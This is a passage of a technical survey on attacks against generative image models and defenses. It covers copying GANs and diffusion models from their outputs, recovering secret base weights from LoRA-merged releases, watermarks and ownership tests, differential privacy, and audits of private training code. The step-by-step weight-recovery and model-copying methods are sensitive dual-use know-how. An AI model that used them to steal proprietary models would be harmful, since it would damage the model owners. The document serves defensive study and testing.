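For the basic attack, Hu and Pang collected 50,000 images from a target GAN and trained a new GAN on them as if they were real photographs. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. The targets were PGGAN and SNGAN, which uses spectral normalization to stabilize training. Hu and Pang trained the targets on either 202,599 celebrity faces from CelebA or 126,277 pictures of churches, all at 64 by 64 pixels.

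In the table, "copy to target" measures accuracy extraction and "copy to real" measures fidelity extraction. Lower values are better for both.

| Target | Data | Target to real | Copy's design | Copy to target | Copy to real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGGAN | Faces | 3.40 | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| PGGAN | Faces | 3.40 | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| PGGAN | Churches | 5.88 | PGGAN | 1.68 | 8.28 |
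| PGGAN | Churches | 5.88 | SNGAN | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| SNGAN | Faces | 7.60 | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN | Faces | 7.60 | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| SNGAN | Churches | 12.72 | PGGAN | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| SNGAN | Churches | 12.72 | SNGAN | 8.76 | 30.04 |

PGGAN made a better copy than SNGAN in every case, even when the target was an SNGAN. An owner who tests copying only with a weak model will therefore underestimate the risk.

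Every copy was farther from the real data than its target was. If the copy's errors were unrelated to the target's, the last column would be roughly the sum of "target to real" and "copy to target". It is higher than that sum in seven of the eight rows, which suggests that copies tend to exaggerate the target's errors. Hu and Pang found the same pattern when they sorted images into 30 groups by their features. The target produced too many images of the common kinds and too few of the rare ones, and the copies exaggerated both errors.

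A low FID shows that the copy and the target produce similar images in similar proportions. The two may still produce different images from the same latent code, because this attack isn't designed to copy how the target maps codes to images. If the target's customers edit faces by changing the code, their saved codes will not produce the same faces on the copy.

Hiding the distribution of the latent codes did not help the owner. Hu and Pang queried a PGGAN with uniformly distributed codes instead of the normally distributed ones it had trained on, and the copies were slightly better. For a PGGAN copy, the FID to the target was 0.98, compared with 1.02 using normally distributed codes.

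### Why more queries help less and less

In fidelity extraction from generated images, the attacker learns about the real data only through the target. If the target is a PGGAN with an FID of 3.40, the copy would normally get no closer to real faces than that. The next table shows the FID between the copy and real faces for different amounts of data.

| Attacker's training data | PGGAN copy | SNGAN copy |
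| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 generated images | 4.93 | 9.29 |
| 70,000 generated images | 4.65 | 8.38 |
| 90,000 generated images | 4.44 | 7.38 |
| 50,000 generated and 20,259 real | 4.54 | 8.16 |
| 50,000 generated and about 40,500 real | 4.15 | 7.02 |
| 50,000 generated and about 60,800 real | 3.78 | 6.59 |

Sun and colleagues conclude from this experiment that attackers have to limit their queries, because extra queries bring in more poor-quality images and can harm the copy. The results don't support such a strong claim. Both copies were still improving at 90,000 images, and only the PGGAN copy showed diminishing returns.

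The idea about poor-quality images comes from a small demonstration in which a GAN learned 25 clusters of points. As Hu and Pang drew more samples, the share that landed close to a cluster fell only slightly, from 94.36 to 94.31 and then 94.15 percent. Good and bad samples grew in almost the same proportion, so an owner should not expect a copier to fail because they collected too many samples.

### Adding real data and the discriminator

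An attacker who has some of the real training images first trains a copy on 50,000 generated images, then adds the real ones and continues training. Hu and Pang call this partial black-box fidelity extraction. Adding real images improved the copy in every combination of copy and target they tested. For example, when an SNGAN copied an SNGAN trained on faces, adding a tenth of the training set lowered the copy's FID to real faces from 17.32 to 11.04. Adding three tenths lowered it to 7.89, almost as low as the target's 7.60.

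Some of this gain comes from having more images. With about 70,000 images in total, replacing 20,000 generated images with real ones lowered the PGGAN copy's FID only from 4.65 to 4.54. A tester should also train a model on the real images alone. Someone with 60,000 real faces may already have enough data for a good model, so only the improvement over that model should be attributed to access to the target.

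In the strongest version, the attacker also has the discriminator and uses it to select generated images. Hu and Pang call this attacker white-box, although the attack doesn't need the generator's parameters. The attacker:

1. uses a tenth of the real training images to convert the discriminator's scores into probabilities;
2. turns each probability $D$ into the ratio $D/(1-D)$, which estimates how much more common such an image is in the real data than in the generated data;
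3. compares the current image with a newly generated one, and switches to the new one if its ratio is higher;
4. otherwise switches with a probability equal to the new ratio divided by the current one;
5. repeats the comparison, keeps the resulting image and starts again until there are 50,000 selected images.

If the current image has a probability of 0.5 and the new one 0.2, their ratios are 1 and 0.25, so the attacker switches a quarter of the time. In the demonstration with 25 clusters, this selection raised the share of good samples from 94.15 to 95.64 percent. On faces and churches, combining the selected images with real data generally gave better copies than using real data without the selection. The method takes more queries, since the attacker discards many images.

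A real attacker doesn't have the target model's training data, so they can't use the copy's distance from that data to decide when to stop training. Hu and Pang therefore stopped when the copy was closest to the target model, and reported its distance from the training data at that point. This makes their results more realistic than if they had picked the smallest distance afterwards.

### What a copy costs

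At an assumed price of 2 cents per image, 50,000 images cost $1,000. The attacker also has to train the copy, so it is misleading to compare only the price of the images with the cost of training the original, which is more than $1,000 for many large models.

Training StyleGAN took about 41 days on one graphics processor (GPU), according to Rawat and colleagues, or roughly $2,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. The diffusion models that Rombach and colleagues wanted to improve on took 150 to 1,000 GPU days, or $7,200 to $48,000 at the same rate. Someone copying a model saves on computation only if the copy is smaller or trains for less time. The $1,000 mainly replaces what the developer spent on collecting data and on failed experiments.

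Copying a model could save an attacker much of the cost of collecting training data. Hu and Pang used 50,000 generated images to copy a StyleGAN that had been trained on more than 3 million photographs of bedrooms. If collecting and checking each photograph cost one cent, the original data set would have cost more than $30,000. Their copy, a PGGAN, had an FID of 4.12 to the StyleGAN and 6.97 to the real photographs, compared with the StyleGAN's 2.65 to the real photographs.

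The copied bedroom model was also a useful starting point for training on other subjects. A PGGAN trained on 168,103 pictures of classrooms reached an FID of 20.34 from scratch and 16.47 when it started from the copy. With 50,000 pictures of kitchens, starting from the copy lowered the FID from 8.83 to 7.59. An attacker might get the same benefit from a free pretrained model, though, so these gains don't necessarily harm StyleGAN's owner.

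### Copying diffusion models

There is much less evidence on diffusion models. Wei and colleagues list model extraction among these models' copyright risks, but found little research on it.

In *Membership is Ownership*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, using only 10 denoising steps per image, and trained a new model from scratch on those images. This procedure is simple to carry out. They used the new model to test a method for proving ownership and did not report its image quality, so it is unclear how good the copy was.

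GAN results are a poor guide to how many images an attacker would need to copy a text-to-image system. A GAN trained on faces produces only faces, whereas a text-to-image system responds to many different prompts, and a copy can learn only from the prompts the attacker sends. An attacker may need few images to copy the system's ability to produce product photographs, even if copying everything it can do would take many. The owner should test the copy on new prompts of the same kind and check whether the images match the prompts, because FID does not take the prompts into account.

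A developer who accuses someone of copying its model needs evidence from the suspected model. Query records are not enough, because a customer who requested 50,000 varied images might be a large design agency.

### Recovering weights from fine-tuned versions

An attacker can sometimes recover a model's exact weights without querying it. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed that a company's secret base model can be recovered from several published versions of it, each fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter that was then merged into the weights.

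The attack exploits the fact that LoRA makes only simple changes. For each layer, published version $i$ has the weights

$$W_i' = W + M_i$$

where $W$ is the secret base and $M_i$ is a matrix of low rank, meaning that far fewer numbers describe it than it has entries. In a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a change of rank 16 takes about 32,000 numbers instead of a million. With one published version, the attacker has a million known values and slightly more than a million unknown ones. With five versions, the attacker has 5 million known values and about 1.16 million unknown ones.

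To find the base, the attacker:

1. starts with the average of the published versions as a guess for $W$;
2. subtracts the guess from each version and keeps only the largest components of the difference, up to the adapter's rank, as an estimate of $M_i$;
3. subtracts each $M_i$ from its version and averages the results to get a better guess for $W$;
4. repeats the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

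Starting with a low rank and raising it gradually made the search more reliable. The attacker can also work out the adapters' ranks, because the difference between two versions' weights has a rank no higher than the sum of their adapters' ranks.

The attack needs no training data and never runs the model. With five fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, it recovered most layers almost exactly, though a few converged poorly. The recovered model produced nearly the same images as the original, even when the adapters came from ordinary users. For Mistral-7B, a language model, the attack took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

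The base weights of both models were already public, so the experiment tested the method without stealing anything. At the time, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer who had released several versions of a secret base model in this way. A company that plans to do so should first run the attack on its own files. Publishing only one merged version gives the attack too little information, and fine-tuning all the weights breaks its assumption that the changes are simple.

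### Making copying harder

A limit on queries is the most direct defense. An SNGAN copy trained on only 10,000 images from a PGGAN face model had an FID above 10 to both the target and the real data. Hu and Pang consider limiting queries the only effective defense against accuracy extraction, because a copier can always learn the distribution of whatever images they receive. But the limit has to be per person, not per account. At 1,000 images a day per account, an attacker needs 50 days to collect 50,000 images with one account, but only one day with 50 accounts.

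Against fidelity extraction, Hu and Pang tested changes to the latent code and to the finished images:

- **Linear interpolation** takes two of the customer's latent codes and generates images from nine points between them.
- **Semantic interpolation** changes one attribute of a face, such as age or hairstyle, and returns a series of similar faces.
- **Output changes** include random noise, slight blurring, JPEG compression and adversarial noise that makes a classifier label every face a goldfish.

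Interpolation works partly because the images become more alike, so the copier learns less from each one. Linear interpolation also produces unusual codes. A random code of 100 values has a length of about 10, but the point halfway between two such codes has a length of only about 7.

Random noise and semantic interpolation kept working as the number of queries rose, while the other defenses became weaker. However, Hu and Pang acknowledge that attackers may be able to remove the noise. Semantic interpolation produces many versions of the same faces, so it suits a service that sells variations of a face, but a customer who orders 50,000 different faces will notice the repetition.

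### Proving that someone stole the weights

Watermarks and ownership tests don't prevent copying. They can only help an owner prove it afterwards, and most of them address stolen weights.

Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, put two marks into a GAN. The first is a backdoor, planted by the owner, that makes the generator add the owner's logo to the image if five values of the latent code are −10. The second is a signature in the weights. Normalization layers multiply each channel by a scaling factor, and training forces these factors to be positive or negative according to a secret pattern. The 448 factors in their DCGAN can store 56 characters.

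The owner first sends the trigger to a suspicious service and looks for the logo. If it appears, the owner can ask a court for access to the weights and read the signature.

Fine-tuning the stolen DCGAN hardly affected the logo, whose similarity to the original fell from 0.97 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. When Ong and colleagues instead added a new logo with the method used to embed the first, the first logo's similarity fell to 0.49, but the generator's FID worsened from about 27 to 36. Neither attack caused any errors in the signature. Reversing a tenth of the signs that encode it raised the FID to 91, so a thief can't easily erase the signature without ruining the model.

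The logo test is easy to block. A range check on latent codes, like the one that catches the BAAAN trigger, would reject a code containing five values of −10. A service that draws its own codes never receives the trigger.

A thief might also claim to have found their own watermark in the model. Ong and colleagues showed that this works against an older method by forging a mark that matched the weights as perfectly as the real one. An owner should therefore deposit the signature with a third party before releasing the model.

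Jiang and colleagues' test uses a secret part of the training set instead of a watermark. Like membership tests on diffusion models, it checks whether the suspicious model reconstructs those images unusually well. The test flags an image if its reconstruction error is below a threshold that only 0.1 percent of images outside the training set should meet. With 5,000 secret images, an unrelated model should produce about 5 flags, and 20 would be enough to reach the required significance of one in a million. On the owner's CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged about 75 percent of the training images, and the rate stayed between 74 and 80 percent after fine-tuning or adding noise to the weights.

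Stolen weights are easy to recognize in this experiment, but the one-in-a-million figure depends on the threshold being accurate. If the threshold actually flagged 0.5 percent of non-members, a model trained independently would produce about 25 flags and fail the test. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold using the owner's model, so a better model from another developer might have lower errors on all images and be flagged wrongly. Their second check doesn't rule this out, because it compares public models with the owner's model and not with the suspected copy. A court should also ask for the number of flags on several unrelated models, and for evidence that nobody else could have trained on the secret images.

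### Proving that someone copied the outputs

Both methods require the stolen weights to remain in the suspect model. When Jiang and colleagues applied their test to the model trained on 50,000 generated images, the test flagged none of the secret images at the 0.1 percent threshold, and its AUC was 0.49. It rejected the ownership claim even though the model was a copy. Ong and colleagues' marks would probably fail too, because ordinary images don't contain the trigger's logo and a new model has its own scaling factors.

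*Supervised GAN Watermarking for Intellectual Property Protection* (2022) fine-tunes a GAN so that every image it generates carries an invisible signature, which a separate decoder can read even after common editing operations. The paper proposes using the signature to trace an image to its generator, but someone who copies the model by training on these images might also teach the copy to produce the signature.

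There is some evidence that a diffusion model can learn a mark in this way. Jiang and colleagues describe a method by Zhao and colleagues, who put a hidden message into all of a diffusion model's training images and then recovered 99.9 percent of the message's bits. Marking the images increased the model's FID by 4.87. A copier could also try to remove the marks before training, and Jiang and colleagues cite several attacks that weaken watermarks while preserving image quality. Before relying on this method, an owner can train one copy on 50,000 marked images and another on the same images after a removal attack, then try to read the signature from each copy's output.

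## Differential privacy and other defenses against leakage

Removing near-duplicates from the training data or limiting queries makes particular attacks harder, but a better attack may still succeed. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a single record, even if the attacker knows the training algorithm and every other record. It requires adding noise during training, which lowers the quality of the generated samples.

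### The definition

A randomized algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the result, whether a trained model or a generated table, would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 22,000 when it is 10.

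The second parameter, $\delta$, allows for rare failures and must be very small. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition with an $\varepsilon$ of 0. With 100,000 records and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, it would expose one person on average. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of private image generators, therefore sets $\delta$ to $1/(N \log N)$ for $N$ training images.

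Two properties make differential privacy practical. Composition means that the privacy losses of several steps add up to a total the data owner can calculate. Post-processing means that nothing anyone does with the result can weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't use the real data again. The owner can therefore generate a million rows from a differentially private model without further privacy loss.

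### Private gradient descent

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Pick a random batch by including each record independently with a small probability $q$.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its length, and one of length 0.5 stays the same.
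4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
6. Add this step's privacy loss to the running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen $\varepsilon$.

Clipping limits one record's effect on the sum to at most $C$, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Random batches also help because a record has no effect on the steps that leave it out.

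The noise disrupts training more in large networks. With $\sigma$ and $C$ both 1, the noise added to the gradients of a network with 3.8 million parameters has a length of about 1,950. The clipped gradients of a batch of 500 records add up to a length of at most 500, even if they all point the same way. Private training therefore works better with large batches and few trainable parameters.

### Adding noise to a GAN

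A GAN's generator never receives a real record, so the owner only needs to protect the information that reaches it from the discriminator. Three designs protect this information at different points.

DPGAN trains the discriminator with DP-SGD. The generator learns only from this private discriminator, so post-processing protects it too.

GS-WGAN trains the discriminator without noise. For each generated image, it clips the gradient that the discriminator passes back to the generator and adds noise to it. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, so it usually has far fewer entries than the discriminator has weights.

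PATE-GAN divides the real records among several discriminators, called teachers. The teachers vote on whether each generated sample is real, and the algorithm adds noise to the vote counts. A student discriminator learns from the generated samples and the noisy votes, and the generator learns from the student. Each person's record reaches only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote per sample.

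| Design | Where the noise enters | What the owner can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPGAN | Training of the discriminator | Generator and discriminator |
| GS-WGAN | Gradient from the discriminator to the generator | Generator only |
| PATE-GAN | Votes of the teachers | Generator and student, but not the teachers |

According to Sun and colleagues, the argument for GS-WGAN is that adding noise throughout the discriminator lowers quality too much. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, however, DPGAN did better than GS-WGAN on all seven data sets.

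### Adding noise to VAEs and diffusion models

In a VAE or a diffusion model, the training loss compares the network's output with a real record or with the noise added to one. No part of the network is shielded from the data as a GAN's generator is, so DP-SGD has to cover every part that trains on private records.

DPDM, the first private diffusion model, makes training more stable by using each image at several noise levels in the same step. It averages the resulting gradients before clipping, so each image's contribution is still limited to the clipping bound $C$ and the privacy guarantee is unchanged. The additional noise levels require more computation.

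Most newer methods train the model on public images without noise, then fine-tune it on the private images with DP-SGD. DP-LDM fine-tunes only the attention layers and the part that represents labels, while DP-LoRA trains only small adapters. Both need less noise because they train fewer parameters. PrivImage makes a noisy count of what the private images show, then pretrains on public images with similar content.

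The guarantee covers only the private images. A person whose photograph is in the pretraining data gets no protection, which is one reason Gong and colleagues refused to use the web-scraped LAION images for pretraining.

An owner also has to check whether any later step uses the private data again. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Tabular Generative Models*, Zhu, Pérez and colleagues (2024) propose a model for tables in which an autoencoder compresses each record and a diffusion model learns the compressed codes. They train the autoencoder with DP-SGD and argue that this also protects the diffusion model, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. This argument appears to be wrong because the codes are computed from the real records, so training the diffusion model uses the private data a second time. Their model produced more realistic tables than two other private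 generators, but some of that advantage may come from weaker protection.

### What the guarantee does to a membership test

The definition limits every membership test directly. Let $S$ be all the results for which the attacker says "member". The probability of $S$ is the true positive rate if the record was in the training data, and the false positive rate if it was not. Therefore

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

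The table shows the highest possible true positive rate when $\delta$ is negligible.

| False positive rate | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.7% | Over 100% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 15% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 1.5% | 30% | Over 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.0027% | 0.15% | 3% | 22% |

A value over 100 percent means the formula sets no limit. Swapping the two data sets in the definition gives a second limit, but it is still 99.3 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 5 and the false positive rate is 1 percent.

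Do and Alabi's attack identified 51 percent of the training-set members of an unprotected CIFAR-10 model at a 1 percent false positive rate. Differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 rules out that success rate. The guarantee at an $\varepsilon$ of 10 is too weak to do so, although the noise may still defeat the attack in practice. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends attacking models with a high $\varepsilon$ to measure their actual leakage, because a value such as 8 gives little indication of the concrete risk.

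### Data extraction and attribute inference

The same argument works for data extraction if $S$ is the set of results from which the attacker recovers a given record. Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a patient's record if it were not in the training data. If the record is in the training data, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 limits that chance to 2.7 in a million, plus $\delta$. With a $\delta$ of 0.00001, the limit is 12.7 in a million, most of which comes from $\delta$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the limit is about 2.2 percent.

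Protection against attribute inference is weaker than the reported $\varepsilon$ suggests. Most software calculates $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing one record. An attacker who knows that a patient is in the data and wants the diagnosis compares two versions of the patient's record, each with a different diagnosis. Replacing one version with the other amounts to one removal and one addition, which can double $\varepsilon$.

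If the attacker initially considers two diagnoses equally likely, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for replacing a record limits the chance of a correct guess to 73 percent, and an $\varepsilon$ of 2 limits it to 88 percent. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin et al., 2025) reports attacks on privately trained classifiers that measured more leakage than the $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a record allows, but no more than the $\varepsilon$ for replacing one allows. An owner who wants to hide attributes should therefore ask for the $\varepsilon$ for replacement.

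### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy protects the contribution of one record and deliberately leaves facts about the population intact. A private model can still reveal the link between smoking and lung disease, for example. Property inference attacks can also still reveal facts about the training set, such as the share of customers with high incomes, because changing one record barely changes that share. The model's owner could hide it by training on a sample where the share is set to a fixed value, such as half, but the generated data would then misrepresent the customers.

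Sun and colleagues list model extraction among the threats that DP-SGD counters, but the definition of differential privacy does not support this. A competitor who copies a generator trained with DP-SGD learns the distribution of its samples, which differential privacy does not hide.

A person with many records gets less protection. By Pradhan and colleagues' formula, having $k$ records multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $k$ and $\delta$ by $1 + e^\varepsilon + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$. For a patient with five records and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the factor between the two probabilities rises from 2.7 to 148, and $\delta$ becomes about 86 times as large. The same applies to a photograph with five copies, so removing duplicates before private training is still useful. To protect patients rather than single visits, the owner can clip the combined gradient of each patient's records.

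### The cost in sample quality

Gong and colleagues trained classifiers on 60,000 images from each private generator and tested them on real images. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent. The CIFAR-10 task has ten classes, and the CelebA task is to identify a celebrity's gender. Classifiers trained on the real images reached about 93 percent on CIFAR-10 and about 98 percent on CelebA.

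| Generator | Public pretraining | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | CelebA, ε = 1 | CelebA, ε = 10 | FID on CIFAR-10, ε = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS-WGAN | No | 20.4 | 21.3 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 194.4 |
| DPGAN | No | 26.2 | 30.5 | 77.9 | 89.2 | 138.7 |
| DPDM | No | 28.9 | 36.8 | 74.5 | 91.8 | 110.1 |
| DP-FETA | No | 35.1 | 43.3 | 82.3 | 94.2 | 114.0 |
| DP-LoRA | Yes | 64.6 | 77.2 | 87.0 | 92.0 | 27.8 |
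| PrivImage | Yes | 74.5 | 78.4 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 13.1 |

Ordinary diffusion models have an FID of about 3 on CIFAR-10, so even the best images in this table are clearly worse. Whether that matters depends on the use. The CelebA images from DP-FETA are nearly as good as real ones for training a gender classifier, but no generator without pretraining produced useful CIFAR-10 images.

Differential privacy lowers accuracy most on tasks with many small classes, because the contribution of one image is harder to hide when there are few others like it. On CIFAR-100, which has only 450 training images per class, the best of the twelve methods in the comparison reached 15.4 percent accuracy at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, compared with about 75 percent for real images.

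Pretraining helps less when the public and private images differ. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, PrivImage reached 47.3 percent at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, while DP-FETA reached 58.0 percent without any public images. Benchmarks often use very similar public and private images. *RAPID* (2025), for instance, pretrains on one set of faces and treats another as private. A hospital with unusual scans would likely benefit less.

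DP-FETA starts training on noisy averages of the private images, from which the model learns rough outlines and colors. *From Easy to Hard* (2025), which introduced the method, reports an FID 28.8 percent lower than DPDM's on average at an $\varepsilon$ of 10. On CIFAR-10, however, Gong and colleagues found that DP-FETA's FID was slightly worse than DPDM's.

*From Easy to Hard++* (2026) presents a successor that also avoids public data, but its experiments still use small diffusion models with 3.8 million parameters, so they don't show what training a large text-to-image system privately from scratch would require.

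Published accuracy figures can also be too high. Several earlier studies chose their best classifier by its accuracy on the private test images, which uses private data without counting the privacy loss. Choosing it instead by a noisy count of correct answers on separate validation images lowered accuracy by 1.33 percent on average at an $\varepsilon$ of 1.

### Audits of private training

The guarantee holds only if the software follows the algorithm, and auditors can test that with a membership attack. They train many models with and without a chosen record and measure the attack's error rates. If $\delta$ is negligible, the true $\varepsilon$ must be at least

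$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\right)$$

An attack with a true positive rate of 20 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.0, which disproves a claim that $\varepsilon$ is 1. In practice, audits use conservative estimates of both rates to account for sampling error.

One audit in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) trained 200,000 models on MNIST, half of them with one extra example. The software's developers claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 0.21, but the audit showed it was above 2.79. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) examined a version of PrivBayes, a generator for tables that is not a deep model. The claimed $\varepsilon$ values of 1.0 and 2.0 were actually at least 2.03 and 3.92, because the software added too little noise.

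*The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) audited six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them by some of PATE-GAN's inventors. All six leaked more than the claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1, even when the attacker saw only generated tables. The audit found 19 privacy violations in the code. Two implementations replaced the teachers with a single discriminator that saw all the data. In another, every teacher ended up seeing every record. The auditors reported the errors in June 2024, but the developers had fixed none of them by February 2025.

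The first public version also had an error that made its samples look better than they should. It copied the exact number of records in each class from the training data without counting this as a privacy loss. Classifiers trained on its output lost about 25 percent of the advantage over guessing reported in the original paper when Ganev and colleagues removed these counts, but only about 3 percent when they kept them.

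Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found errors in differential privacy software by running it on two data sets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers, and comparing the intermediate values. This method doesn't require training thousands of models, and it uncovered 13 violations across 12 open-source libraries. In Synthcity, one setting turned off all the noise in PrivBayes. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine could use twice the reported $\varepsilon$ on a numeric column.

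A common shortcut in DP-SGD also invalidates the privacy calculation. Many developers shuffle the data and divide it into fixed batches because this is faster than drawing each batch independently, but they report the $\varepsilon$ for independent draws. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured an $\varepsilon$ of 3.46 for a classifier trained with batches of 100 and a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1. With batches of 1,000, they measured 0.96 and so found no violation. The largest gaps between measured and claimed values required strong attackers and small batches. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large-scale implementations still shuffle.

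An audit that finds no violation is weaker evidence than one that finds a violation. With the 400 test runs that Ganev and colleagues used, even a perfect attack could show only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 4.7, so the audit could not disprove a claim that it is 10. Gong and colleagues did not audit the generators they compared, partly because the methods already have a theoretical guarantee, but the errors in PATE-GAN show that such a guarantee is not enough.

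### Defenses without a guarantee

Other defenses are meant to reduce memorization but do not place a mathematical limit on it. A proper test of them requires an attacker who knows the defense and can use it to train their own models, some with the target record and some without.

**Weight normalization and dropout** both reduce overfitting. Weight normalization adjusts the length and direction of each weight vector separately, while dropout switches off random neurons during training. Sun and colleagues report that weight normalization often made GAN training unstable, and that even a little dropout blurred the images and slowed training. They give no attack success rates for either defense. Since a model can memorize records before it overfits, neither defense reliably prevents leakage.

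privGAN trains several GANs on separate parts of the data, along with a network that learns to identify which generator produced a sample. The generators learn to fool this network, which discourages each one from reproducing details that appear only in its own part of the data. Zhu and colleagues consider such designs more effective than simple defenses, but the designs work only for one type of model. The owner should keep the discriminators private because they still train on real records without noise.

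**Larger training sets** are the defense with the best evidence. Chen and colleagues' tests showed that they make attacks on generated records much less accurate but do little to protect a published discriminator. Attackers gain little from knowing about this defense because it has no mechanism to get around. However, some data holders, such as hospitals, cannot always get more records.

**Distillation** means training a new model on the original's samples and releasing only the new one. Jiang and colleagues' ownership test failed on a distilled model, but they did not design the test to attack such models. If the original reproduces a training image, the new model may learn that image too. Quality also falls, as it did in Hu and Pang's copies of GANs.

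Model owners should treat weight normalization, dropout, privGAN and distillation as untested against informed attackers. Differential privacy is the only defense discussed here whose protection does not depend on what the attacker knows.

### Matching defenses to threats

Some defenses from earlier sections do not address leaks of training data. Smoothing a VAE protects it from altered inputs, and adding noise to finished images mainly hinders copying.

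| Threat | Defense | Evidence | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership inference from a discriminator | Delete it, or train it with DP-SGD | Unprotected discriminators identified patients with an AUC of 0.98 or more | None if deleted; lower sample quality with DP-SGD |
| Membership inference from samples or weights | Differential privacy with ε near 1, plus an audit | Proof: at most 2.7% true positives at 1% false positives | CIFAR-10 accuracy of 74.5% with public pretraining and 35.1% without, compared with about 93% for real images |
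| Attribute inference | Differential privacy, with ε calculated for replacing a record | Proof; Pradhan and colleagues' audits of classifiers | More noise for the same ε |
| Data extraction | Deduplication, then differential privacy | Proof for single records; 23% fewer images recovered after deduplication alone | Retraining and lower sample quality |
| Property inference | Train on a sample with a fixed share | Reasoning only; differential privacy does not help | Generated data misrepresent the population |
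| Model extraction | Limit queries per person | A GAN copy made from 10,000 images had an FID above 10 | Restricts legitimate customers with large orders |
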